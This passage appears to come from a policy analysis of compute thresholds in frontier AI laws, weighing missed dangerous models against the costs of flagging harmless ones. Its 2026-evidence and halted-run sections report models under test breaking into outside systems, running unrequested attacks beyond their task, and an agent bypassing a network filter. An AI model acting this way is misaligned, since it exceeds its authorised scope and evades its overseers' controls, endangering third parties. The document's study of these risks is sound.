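A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this and similar ways can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of about ten. A model that would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations from scratch might then need only 5 × 10²⁵, half the state threshold. As first signed, New York's act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, JD Supra reports. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes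 how a March 2026 amendment replaced the state's definition with California's, and this change removed the clause on distillation.

Another route is to use more computation when someone runs the model instead of when the developer trains it. A model can work on a problem for longer, or try many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less in training. For mathematics and coding, the reduction in training can be larger, but it requires far more computation at use. This might be much too expensive for a company serving millions of customers but not for an attacker with one hard problem. No threshold in the four laws counts computation at use.

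Changes after the main training run are harder to assess. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count because it usually took around 1% of the original training compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a model may become much more capable while the compute total used in the state laws barely changes. Reinforcement learning has since become a bigger part of training, which strengthens the case for counting it.

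Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Freshfields. A modification that removed the model's safeguards using little compute would fall well below that threshold.

Multiplying all these savings together would be wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure them, and the methods may partly overlap. Fouchier's estimate for bird flu had the same weakness.

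The four laws may also miss specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and might help someone design a more harmful virus. The state laws apply only to a "foundation model", defined as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The EU rules likewise require significant generality. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside all four laws, however much compute its training used. The 2023 federal order had a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its main one, but none of the four laws has an equivalent.

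The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The states rely on compute alone. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

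### How quickly a fixed threshold loses sensitivity

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of about five to 14 months. The rate may have changed since.

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the compute required for it then halves every eight months. Suppose also that the number of training runs above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so ten times as many runs exceed 10²⁵ operations as exceed 10²⁶. For simplicity, every run with enough compute for the capability counts as hazardous.

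| Months after the first dangerous model | Compute needed | Sensitivity of a 10²⁶ threshold | Sensitivity of a 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 10²⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 100% |
| 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 100% |
| 40 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 12.5% | 100% |
| 48 | 6.25 × 10²⁴ | about 6% | about 63% |

The state threshold catches every dangerous model for 16 months, then loses half its sensitivity every eight months. The EU threshold catches every dangerous model for about 27 months longer. If the halving time is five months instead of eight, the state threshold starts to miss dangerous models after ten months. If it is 14 months, the misses start after 28 months.

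In every version of the example, the threshold flags the first developer to reach the dangerous capability and anyone who copies it soon afterwards by similar means. A compute threshold is therefore fairly good at giving early warning but bad at finding the cheaper models that come later, which more people can afford to train. How much these misses matter depends on what society does with the warning. If software companies spend the 16 months fixing the weaknesses that the first model found, the later models may no longer be so dangerous.

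Legislators could let the threshold fall automatically as algorithms improve. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that developers could expect to match, on common benchmarks, the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. In the worked example, such a rule would have kept up with better algorithms. But it would have required developers to predict benchmark results before training, and avoiding such predictions is a major advantage of using compute.

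Officials can instead revise the number. The European Commission can do so through secondary legislation, and describes the 10²⁵ threshold as "currently under review". California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, but it cannot change the law itself. There may also be reasons to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that a fixed threshold covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and that experience may show that the models just above it pose little risk.

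### Before and after release

The state laws screen training runs, but they mostly operate after training. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a model, and in all three laws "deploy" means making the model available to someone outside the company. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a model becomes dangerous in the first week, the next summary could be almost three months away.

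The EU's two-week deadline is better in this respect, but the definition of a general-purpose model in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that built a very capable model and kept it for its own research could argue that the duties did not yet apply.

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which models under test broke into outside organisations' real systems. Someone might also steal an unreleased model. A rule that applies only from release would come too late in either case, just as the US biosecurity board first considered the ferret experiments only after the viruses existed.

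If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can later add filters, block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published copies. The first premise of the argument for a wide net, that a miss can be catastrophic and irreversible, therefore fits published weights much better than models that stay on a company's own machines.

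Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since, and benchmarks may not measure the most dangerous skills. If an open model matched the first dangerous model in the worked example after three months, training it would take roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, well above both thresholds. The screen would catch the model, but its developer might still publish the weights soon afterwards, because none of the state laws requires developers to wait for approval.

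### What the 2026 evidence shows

In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tried a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

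These runs were entirely simulated and did not include the filters, so 29.2% is not the chance that the released model would carry out a real attack, let alone cause a catastrophe. Still, the institute did not build Astra and has no model to sell, and the rise from one model to the next is large.

The findings on biology are more mixed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A randomised trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit for novices helped by mid-2025 models.

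These results can all be true, because much laboratory work depends on practice, and a trained team may know enough to use good advice that a beginner cannot follow. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a modest effect. The trial is good evidence against the claim that any malicious beginner could have made a virus with a chatbot in 2025, but weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, for which nobody appears to have published a comparable trial.

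All of these are frontier models, and the most recent ones are presumably above the thresholds, so the thresholds don't miss them. But models trained with less compute will probably be able to do the same things later. If that takes two or three years, the current evidence about Astra allows a fair guess at what models below a 10²⁶ threshold will be able to do towards the end of the decade.

Sceptics can accept the test results and still doubt that a catastrophe would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a capability does not automatically give anyone power over the world, and that the best defences against misuse are often outside the model. Email filters, for instance, stop fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Worried researchers reply that capabilities are improving faster than most institutions can adapt, and that a test that finds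 a model safe may have failed to bring out what it can do. Both sides seem partly right, but their arguments have different implications for M. Good outside defences make every miss less harmful, but they take time to put in place, and after a miss nobody knows that they need to start.

### Why M is harder to estimate than for pathogens

Lipsitch and Inglesby could at least start from records of laboratory infections, but AI has no similar records. Developers have disclosed some incidents, but nobody knows how many went unnoticed or how many model-years of testing to divide them by to get a rate.

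The new laws require California to publish a summary of critical safety incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. But they define these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped from a test and damaged a company's computers without hurting anyone might well not qualify. Near misses may therefore go unrecorded, as they often do in biology, even though estimates of rare disasters usually depend on them.

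Disagreements about the probability of an AI disaster are also harder to trace. The two sides in the bird flu debate gave very different estimates, but they multiplied the probabilities of broadly the same steps, so a reader can see where they disagree. Researchers who disagree about AI do not share a list of steps. Some have in mind a terrorist with a chatbot, while others worry about a model that escapes human control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers concern all future AI, so even if they were accurate, they would not give the chance that one missed model causes a disaster.

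The evidence settles so little about M that serious people would defend values near both $500 and $50 billion. The state laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If review would remove half the risk from a hazardous model, M is $500 for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and $50 billion for one with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss.

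AI has one advantage over pathogens, because a developer can test a finished model before releasing it. Scientists who want to know whether a modified virus spreads through the air have to make the virus, which creates the danger. A developer also has to make the model first, and the incidents of 2026 show that testing it carries risk, but most people who might misuse a model cannot do so until they have access to it. If testers find that it can help with an attack, the developer can add safeguards, limit access or withhold the model, so a review after training can still remove much of the risk from misuse. It removes less if the weights are published, since users can later improve the model in ways the testers never tried.

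There are also far fewer projects to screen than in pathogen research. At the end of 2024, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would have flagged about 20 more models. If one of them was hazardous, the change would have been worthwhile if M was more than 19 times F, compared with 225 times for the wide pathogen screen. With M at $50 million, as in the earlier example, each flag could have cost up to about $2.6 million. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 20 was hazardous, M had to be at least about 200 times F, and each flag could have cost no more than about $250,000. The number of models above 10²⁵ has grown since, and each harmless one adds to the cost of the lower threshold.

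## What do false positives cost in frontier AI?

Compute thresholds still flag very few harmless models compared with screening in pathogen research. But the number of models above the thresholds is rising quickly, and a flag can lead to anything from a few weeks of paperwork to an abandoned training run.

### How many models, and whose?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Only twelve developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19. The rest come from Meta, Mistral, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list stops in mid-2025, does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and leaves out 22 models that might have reached 10²⁵ operations. When developers published too little information about training, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores,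 a method that is typically off by a factor of about two.

Many more models will soon exceed the higher threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment stalls, the figures are about 10 and 61, and if it booms they are about 80 and 528. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens more models would probably cross the EU's lower threshold within months.

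Epoch does not forecast the number of developers. The twelve developers on its list average just under three models each, so 30 models would mean about eleven developers. At that rate, 235 models would mean 85 developers, but that is probably far too many, because the count is cumulative and the leading developers release new models every year. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed "only about 5-15 providers" in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the European Commission to narrow it.

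A screen for frontier AI would cover a dozen companies, few enough for a regulator to know each by name, rather than tens of thousands of grant applications. The 500 harmless proposals in the earlier example would often come from small laboratories, where the scientist who fills in the form would otherwise be running the experiment, whereas each AI company has lawyers and safety staff. As *Training Compute Thresholds* points out, compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts anyone who cannot afford a very large run. But wrongly stopping one run could waste more money than a whole programme of research grants, and it would affect a noticeable share of the field.

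Regulators could keep the number of flagged models low by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run. In Epoch's median scenario, only about eleven notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. A moving threshold would therefore flag far fewer harmless models, but it would also stop covering lower-compute models that had caught up with the first dangerous one.

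### The cases that worry critics

Many firms adapt other companies' models to a particular job, such as handling insurance claims, but they rarely use enough compute to cross a regulatory threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The EU's threshold for modifications is a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a threshold of 15%, because 14.4% was the point in their data where fine-tuning began to produce a statistically significant improvement in performance, of about 2%. Even 15% of a 10²⁶ run is 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than some models on Epoch's list took to train.

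Developers who publish their weights have more reason to worry. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. In the EU, crossing the threshold also adds documentation duties for these developers. The law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. Still, the open models on Epoch's list come from companies such as Meta and Nvidia, not from groups of volunteers.

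No university appears on the list either. Epoch expects computing power per dollar to grow by about 30% a year, and at that rate the chips for a given run would take almost nine years to become ten times cheaper. Academics are more likely to suffer indirectly, if a company decides it is no longer worth publishing a flagged model's weights.

That leaves large models with no dangerous capability. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against relying on compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Her examples included Falcon-180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, which much smaller models had overtaken within a year. (Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so neither threshold would have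 flagged it, but the same thing can happen to models that are over the line.)

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the thresholds' role as a first filter. Both sides have since gained some support. The most worrying test results of 2026 came from frontier models, as one would expect if compute tracks risk. But the EU's fixed number has become outdated, as Hooker expected, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, was still asking whether compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for risk. California's governor raised a similar question when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later he signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold and lighter duties.

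Epoch's list probably contains some false positives. It includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, because of their quality and their makers' resources. These could help with fraud or propaganda, but it is hard to see how one could cause a catastrophe. Whether they legally count as general-purpose models is a separate question. If a model does count, its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission then decides, according to the law firm Steptoe. The code's chairs wanted this procedure to be "rapid and reliable", since a correction that arrives after the model is obsolete does little good.

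### What paperwork costs

The best official figure for the cost of simple reporting comes from a US rule that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters report to the government. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, cites the government's estimate that about 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this reporting. That is about 333 hours per company, or roughly two months of one person's work, which would cost about $50,000 at $150 an hour.

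CCIA objected that quarterly reports were too frequent and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. But it did not offer a higher cost estimate, and even if the government's estimate was five times too low, the cost would be $250,000.

Full compliance with the EU's rules requires more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost per model under a strict draft of the AI Act. It assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months testing a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the tests by a third. Its documentation figure comes mainly from the European Commission's estimate of about €330,000 for a quality management system.

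| Training compute | Internal testing | External testing | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | about €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | about €1 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible. The percentages are too low because they compare the cost of compliance with the cost of buying a whole computing cluster and paying staff for a year, and the cluster can train other models afterwards. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For a model like that, €1 million is perhaps 2% to 5% of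 the training cost, which is still affordable but about ten times the share in the table.

The extra cost may be lower in practice, since the largest developers already do much of what the law requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the code's safety measures. But companies may not follow their own documents, and a new entrant would have to develop all of these practices from scratch.

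Providers must complete some of the paperwork whether or not their models are flagged. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data among the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size. Companies do not always comply. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that one GPT-5.6 model had a public summary and another did not. An estimate that assumes full compliance will overstate both what companies spend and what the public gets.

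### What outside testing costs

The Future Society's figures for external testing, between €101,000 and €410,000 per model, are much less certain than its figures for salaries. Academics and non-profit groups did most of this testing in 2023, so there was no market price, and the estimate relies on interviews and comparisons with industries such as cars and medical devices. Auditors were also scarce. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 required a yearly outside audit, but only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law has no such requirement, so the Illinois audits may provide the first good evidence about prices.

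Suppose outside testing of a 10²⁶ model costs ten times the estimate, or €4.1 million. The total bill is then about €5 million, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the investment. A company could easily afford that, but the test may still not be worth its cost to society. In the earlier example of 20 flagged models, with M at $50 million and one model hazardous, a flag had to cost less than about $2.6 million. The original estimate is well below that limit, but the higher one exceeds it. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 20 is hazardous, the limit falls to $250,000, and even the original estimate is too high. Reporting alone, at $50,000, would be below the limit in every case if it removed as much of the risk as testing, but it almost certainly does not.

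The estimate also includes the testers' salaries but not the sales lost if testing delays a finished model. By The Future Society's formula, internal tests of a 10²⁶ model take more than five months. The company may lose no sales if it can run the tests while it is still improving the model, but if it has to hold back a finished product for five months, the lost sales could easily be a hundred times the salaries.

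### What a halted run costs

Until 2026 there was almost no evidence about what happens when a leading developer stops training. Then several incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause theirs. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused training after its models breached outside organisations during tests, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

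| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end announced by early October |

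The September pause was by far the broadest. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced it to an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, and it does not appear to have announced a restart by 7 October.

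No law required these pauses, and in each case something had already gone wrong, so none was a false positive of a legal screen. They are useful here only as evidence of what a halt does to a company, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so two weeks without some of its training did not ruin the product. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That delay would probably have happened without a pause.

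Neither company seems to have published the cost of a false positive, but the value that idle chips lose gives a very rough lower estimate. The Future Society priced the hardware for a 10²⁶ run at about €1.9 billion, and Epoch assumes that such hardware loses 36% of its value each year. If it sat completely idle for two weeks, it would lose about €27 million in value. A $10 billion cluster, a size Epoch described as already under construction in 2025, would lose about $140 million. A company can usually reduce this loss by giving the chips other work, but it may also fall behind a rival, which could cost far more.

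A legal halt would probably do more damage than a voluntary one of the same length. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when, and could resume once satisfied. A regulator might interrupt a run at the worst moment and take months to clear it. Even at €27 million per flag, with one hazardous model among 20, M would have to exceed roughly €500 million. Plausible values of M for frontier models range from far below that to far above it.

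### Lives lost to delay

Wasted chips may be the smallest part of the loss. If AI leads to better medicine and faster economic growth, a delay also postpones these benefits, and some people will die before receiving them. The same argument applies to a suspended tuberculosis study, but AI's possible benefits are much larger and much more speculative.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs the cost of false positives against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI that raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Growth and risk both stop when the society switches it off. Using estimates of how much people pay to avoid risks to their lives, Jones values a year of life at present at about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long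 as this multiple is less than the growth rate divided by the risk, a ratio of ten in this example.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so the multiple rises until it reaches ten. How quickly it rises depends on how much people gain from extra income. If every doubling of income adds as much to their welfare as the last, the multiple takes 40 years to reach ten. By then incomes have risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds less than the last, so that welfare approaches an upper limit, the society should stop after four and a half years, when incomes are up by 57% and the chance of extinction is about 4%. The table applies the same rule to other levels of risk.

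| Chance of extinction per year | Years of AI if each doubling of income adds equally to welfare | Years of AI if the gains fade quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 11 |
| 1% | 40 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the time people should run AI from 40 years to zero, and no one can currently measure the risk that precisely. Jones also considers an AI that makes people live longer. If it halves the death rate, the one-off risk of extinction that people should accept rises from a few per cent to roughly a quarter, even when the benefit of extra income falls quickly. This is because an extra decade of life adds about as much as the one before, unlike extra consumption.

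In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, gave everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy young adult, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

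That figure compares launching with never launching, which is not the choice a regulator faces. The loss from waiting is much smaller. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For a two-week delay, the threshold is about 0.03 percentage points, or one in 3,400.

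The best delay therefore depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, it is worth waiting about four years. If it starts at 20% but falls by only a fiftieth of its value each year, or if it starts at 1% and halves every year, there is no reason to wait. Bostrom's own, more detailed models often favour moving quickly to a very capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

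Including future generations reverses the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself calculated that, if everyone who might ever live counts, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are consistent because they answer the question for different groups of people. Jones (2025) finds a case for caution even without counting future people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* he notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to fight a COVID-19 death risk of roughly 0.3%, and concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios. For the United States that is about $300 billion, roughly 6,000 times what The Future Society's estimate implies for 30 models.

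In all these models, AI is a single project that society can speed up or slow down, but a screen stops one developer's model and leaves the others running. If twelve companies contribute equally to progress and a false positive stops one of them for two weeks, the field loses a little over a day. If that postponed the end of all deaths by the same amount, about 200,000 more people would die. If the screen stopped 20 models and only one was hazardous, the 19 false positives would lead to 3.8 million deaths, and the screen would be worthwhile only if reviewing the hazardous model reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 2,200. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold falls to one in 22,000. A company that only has to file a report can keep training while it writes, so the requirement would cause no deaths from delay.

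## Does a wide net make reviewers miss more, and can tiers prevent it?

The argument for a wide net assumes that reviewers stay just as careful when the screen sends them more projects. The worked example has so far assumed this too, by counting a hazardous project as caught once the screen flags it. But flagging a project doesn't prevent harm if reviewers then miss the danger and clear it.

### A bigger pile

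In the example, the narrow screen sends reviewers 57 files, seven of them hazardous, and the wide one sends about 509, nine of them hazardous. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the hazards in the small pile but only 60% in the large one. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The reviewers would catch 6.3 hazards on average with the narrow screen and 5.4 with the wide one. They would catch more with the wide screen only if they recognised more than 70% of the hazards in the large pile.

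Even above that level, the maximum price at which the wide screen is worth having falls when reviewers are less likely to recognise a hazard. M is still $50 million in the table, but it now means the harm averted each time reviewers recognise a hazard.

| Share of hazards that reviewers recognise in the large pile | Hazards caught | Compared with the narrow screen | Wide screen worthwhile if a flag costs less than |
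|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.1 | 1.8 more | $200,000 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 0.9 more | $100,000 |
| 75% | 6.75 | 0.45 more | $50,000 |
| 70% | 6.3 | the same | never worthwhile |
| 60% | 5.4 | 0.9 fewer | never worthwhile |

One reason recognition might fall is lack of time. Reviewers with 2,000 hours a year can spend 35 hours on each of 57 files, but less than four hours on each of 509. Money can solve much of this. Reading the extra 452 files just as carefully would cost about $2.4 million at $150 an hour, far less than the $90 million of harm that 1.8 more hazards represent. A funder gets the bad result by widening the screen without hiring more reviewers. Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them, though, especially if every funder needs virologists at once.

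Extra staff do not solve the problem that hazardous files are rarer in the large pile. About one file in eight is hazardous in the small pile, compared with one in 57 in the large one. A reviewer who has read fifty harmless files in a row may well expect the next one to be harmless too.

### What happens when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied this expectation by asking people to search images. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Others have since found this low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms. Training does not reliably prevent the effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists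 and airport screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other items but become more reluctant to report them, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average increase in reluctance was large, but smaller studies tended to report the biggest increases, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

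Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because an ambiguous file deserves more suspicion when one in eight files in its pile is hazardous than when one in 57 is. But reviewers make a mistake when they apply the large pile's low odds to every file in it, including the 57 that a narrow trigger would have picked out.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tested seven changes to the task, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. Since searching in pairs did not help, a committee may not be immune either.

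Incentives may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned a larger reward than others, although rarity still affected them more than reward did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, attributes the misses to lapses of attention. If this is right, the risk of a miss is greatest when reviewers read many routine forms in one sitting.

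These experiments apply only loosely to expert committees. A person searching an image usually decides alone, within seconds, and knows what the target looks like. A committee has days, can ask the scientist questions, and may not agree on what counts as a target. Godbold's three reviewers, for example, split on seven of 22 papers. Rarity also changes much less in screening. Moving from the narrow screen to the wide one cuts the share of hazardous files by about ten percentage points, whereas the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected involve drops of 25 to 48 points, and bigger drops led to bigger shifts.

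Without feedback, the effect might even reverse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In related experiments, people sorted items into categories without feedback, and as one category became rarer, they began to put more doubtful cases into it. Research reviewers almost never learn whether a project they cleared was hazardous, so they may behave more like the people who got no feedback. A wide screen might then lead them to treat milder and milder experiments as dangerous, and so to hold up more harmless projects rather than miss more hazards.

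So the experiments make it plausible that recognition would fall, but they don't show by how much, and 60% could easily be too pessimistic. A direct test would give biosafety committees the same hazardous proposals mixed with either a few harmless ones or many. Nobody seems to have published such a test for biosafety committees or for AI regulators, although the regulators' caseload is still small.

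For now, the evidence from practice is mostly experts' expectations. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to give institutions' biosafety officers a lot of extra work, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which must write the standards and test the screening software, will have enough money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. If Congress does not provide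 the money, the screen will be wide but have too few people to run it, though software will do most of the initial sorting.

### Why scientists may flag too much

The number of files also depends on what scientists can be punished for. Under the US government's July 2026 policy, a scientist who deliberately gives a false negative attestation (a written statement that the project is not even potentially dangerous gain-of-function research) can lose current federal research funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy lists no penalty for flagging a harmless project.

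The same five-year maximum applies to a failure to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research that nobody anticipated, even if the failure is an honest mistake. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's, and an official at the institution must certify every application. Institutions may also face claims under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

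Suppose a scientist receives $400,000 a year in federal funds, so that a five-year ban would cost $2 million, and that flagging a project costs $20,000 in time and delay. By the break-even formula, flagging is cheaper whenever the chance of punishment for not flagging is above about 1%. A university that receives $100 million a year could in theory lose $500 million, so its cut-off is about one in 25,000. Its certifying official therefore has reason to flag projects that the scientist would not. Lawyers tend to plan for the maximum penalty a rule permits, even though federal officials would probably never impose it on a whole university.

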